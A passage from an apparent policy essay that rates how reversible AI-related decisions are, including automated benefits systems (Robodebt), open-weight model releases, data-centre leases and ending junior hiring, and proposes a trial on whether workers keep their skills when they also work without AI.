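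| Automated benefits decisions | Days to stop, years to repair | Caseworkers, reviews and repayments | Caseworkers, reasons for past decisions | Agency, and perhaps legislature or courts | Errors passed to other agencies | Hard |
| Open-weight release | No end date | No sum is enough | List of who has copies | Everyone with a copy | Yes | Irreversible |
| Ten-year data-centre lease | Up to ten years, less with a new tenant | Rent that a new tenant doesn't cover | Few | Landlord, and perhaps lenders | None | Expensive but limited |
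| End of junior hiring | As long as training takes | Wages and teaching time | A generation of skilled staff | Employer and new recruits | None | Easy in the first year, hard after several |

The coding assistant gets the best rating because experienced programmers can still work without it. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that the rating would be worse for a team that had learned to program with AI. It would also be worse if AI had written more code than the team could maintain by hand. A team could test whether it can still work without the assistant by fixing a few real bugs on its own each month.

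Automated benefits decisions rate poorly for reversibility because the harm they cause can take years to repair. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations, without AI, to demand money from welfare recipients. By the time the government abandoned the method in 2019, it had unlawfully collected about A$750 million from some 381,000 people, and it was still agreeing to pay compensation in 2025. An agency could make its decisions easier to reverse by recording the reasons for each one and having caseworkers decide a random 5% of cases themselves. The sample would reveal errors sooner and keep some staff in practice.

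Nothing done after an open-weight release can change its rating, although the copies will matter less once better models are widely available. The developer can reduce the risk only before release, for example by first offering the model through its own servers for six months, then releasing the weights if no serious misuse appears.

The most a company can lose by leaving a lease early is the rent it still owes. Suppose it pays $100 million a year for a data centre and wants to leave after three years, with $700 million still to pay. If a new tenant will pay 60% of the rent, the company loses $280 million. If demand for computing has collapsed and a tenant will pay only 20%, it loses $560 million. The second case matters more, because companies are most likely to want to leave when everyone else does. A break clause or a building that suits other kinds of computing would improve the rating,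 but customers' reliance on the data centre may make it worse. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues that a system becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption. If hospitals came to rely on the data centre, the harm from closing it would go far beyond the rent, because it would disrupt their work.

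An employer that ends junior hiring can make up for one missed intake the next year, but after four missed intakes the hypothetical audit office could no longer prevent a shortage on its own. The rating would improve if rivals kept training people or if AI tutors shortened the training. Contractor and Reyes's result gives some hope that tutors could do this, but it showed only one week of better test scores, and qualifying as an auditor takes much more.

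### Choosing when to act

These ratings support early action on open-weight releases, benefits systems and junior hiring, because stopping later would leave much of the damage in place. They support waiting on coding assistants, where an employer can learn from use and change its mind. Staged deployment is a practical way to wait. Preparing only for a crisis looks risky if Gan and Gan are right, because an emergency law can't supply trained people immediately. The Australian bank's retreat slightly favours securing safeguards first, since the staff had a union that could challenge the decision. Practice requirements and break clauses may be good targets for a small intervention, though the evidence that modest practice preserves much skill still comes mostly from simulations.

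A trial could settle much of the disagreement about skill loss. Researchers could assign similar teams to do none, 10% or 20% of their work without AI for two years, test their unaided performance every six months, and then remove the AI for three months. If skills declined slowly and recovered within weeks, as the Norwegian results suggest they might, most workplace deployments would be safe to try. If the skills of teams without practice declined sharply and barely recovered, employers would need rules requiring regular practice without AI before they delegated the work to it.
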